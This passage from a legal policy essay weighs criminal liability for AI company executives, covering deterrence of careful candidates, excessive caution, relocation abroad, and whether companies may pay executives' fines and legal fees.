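Personal liability might also drive away the people who would take it most seriously. A cautious executive could decline the job, leaving it to someone who ignores small risks of prison or is certain that the model is safe. Polinsky and Shavell's example suggests that companies would respond by paying more, which would fill the vacancy but not necessarily with a more careful person.

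The best reply is that a good law makes the job safer for careful people than for reckless ones. An executive who can show she took reasonable steps should have little to fear, and disqualification can remove one who did not. This assumes she can predict what a court will consider reasonable, which is why approved codes of practice matter so much for recruitment.

### Too much caution, or a move abroad

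If courts sometimes convict careful people, executives may take excessive precautions or avoid useful products altogether. Polinsky and Shavell consider this a general weakness of punishing employees, which is worse when employees dislike risk. The problem is greater for AI because an executive receives only a small part of the benefit of a good release. Suppose a medical model would bring her $50 million and the public $5 billion. If she considered the legal risk as bad as losing $60 million, she would not release the model, and the public would lose far more than she saved.

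The risk of making executives too cautious is a good reason to punish only serious departures from a known standard, and to let regulators confirm in advance that a company's safeguards meet it. It is a weaker reason to have no offence. Companies racing each other are more likely to be too careless than too cautious, and a month's delay to a useful product is easier to reverse than the release of a dangerous model's weights.

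A company could also move its testing or its headquarters to a country with no such offence. Legislators could limit the benefit of moving by applying the law to anyone who supplies a model to customers in their country. A chief executive would then have to give up a large market or avoid travelling there for fear of arrest, as happened to Pavel Durov, the head of Telegram, at a French airport. A law about supply would not cover a dangerous test of an unreleased model overseas. Only an agreement between governments could cover such tests, and a small country acting alone might lose access to the best models.

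### Who pays the executive's costs?

Insurance and indemnities can remove much of the threat. If a conviction brings a $10 million fine and the company reimburses it, the fine adds nothing to J. Polinsky and Shavell would nevertheless allow such arrangements if the company's and the employee's payments together covered all the harm, because the company would then bear the cost of any carelessness that reimbursement encouraged. That argument fails for a company that can pay for only a sixteenth of the harm from a catastrophe.

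Legal fees should be treated differently from fines. An innocent executive needs a good lawyer, and few people would accept the job if a long trial could ruin them even after an acquittal. But good lawyers also make a guilty executive more likely to escape conviction, which lowers c. A fair compromise would let the company or its insurer pay for an executive's defence, require her to repay the money if a court found that she had knowingly exposed people to danger, and ban anyone from reimbursing the fine. She would still have better lawyers than most defendants, so the prosecutor would need experts and funding to match.
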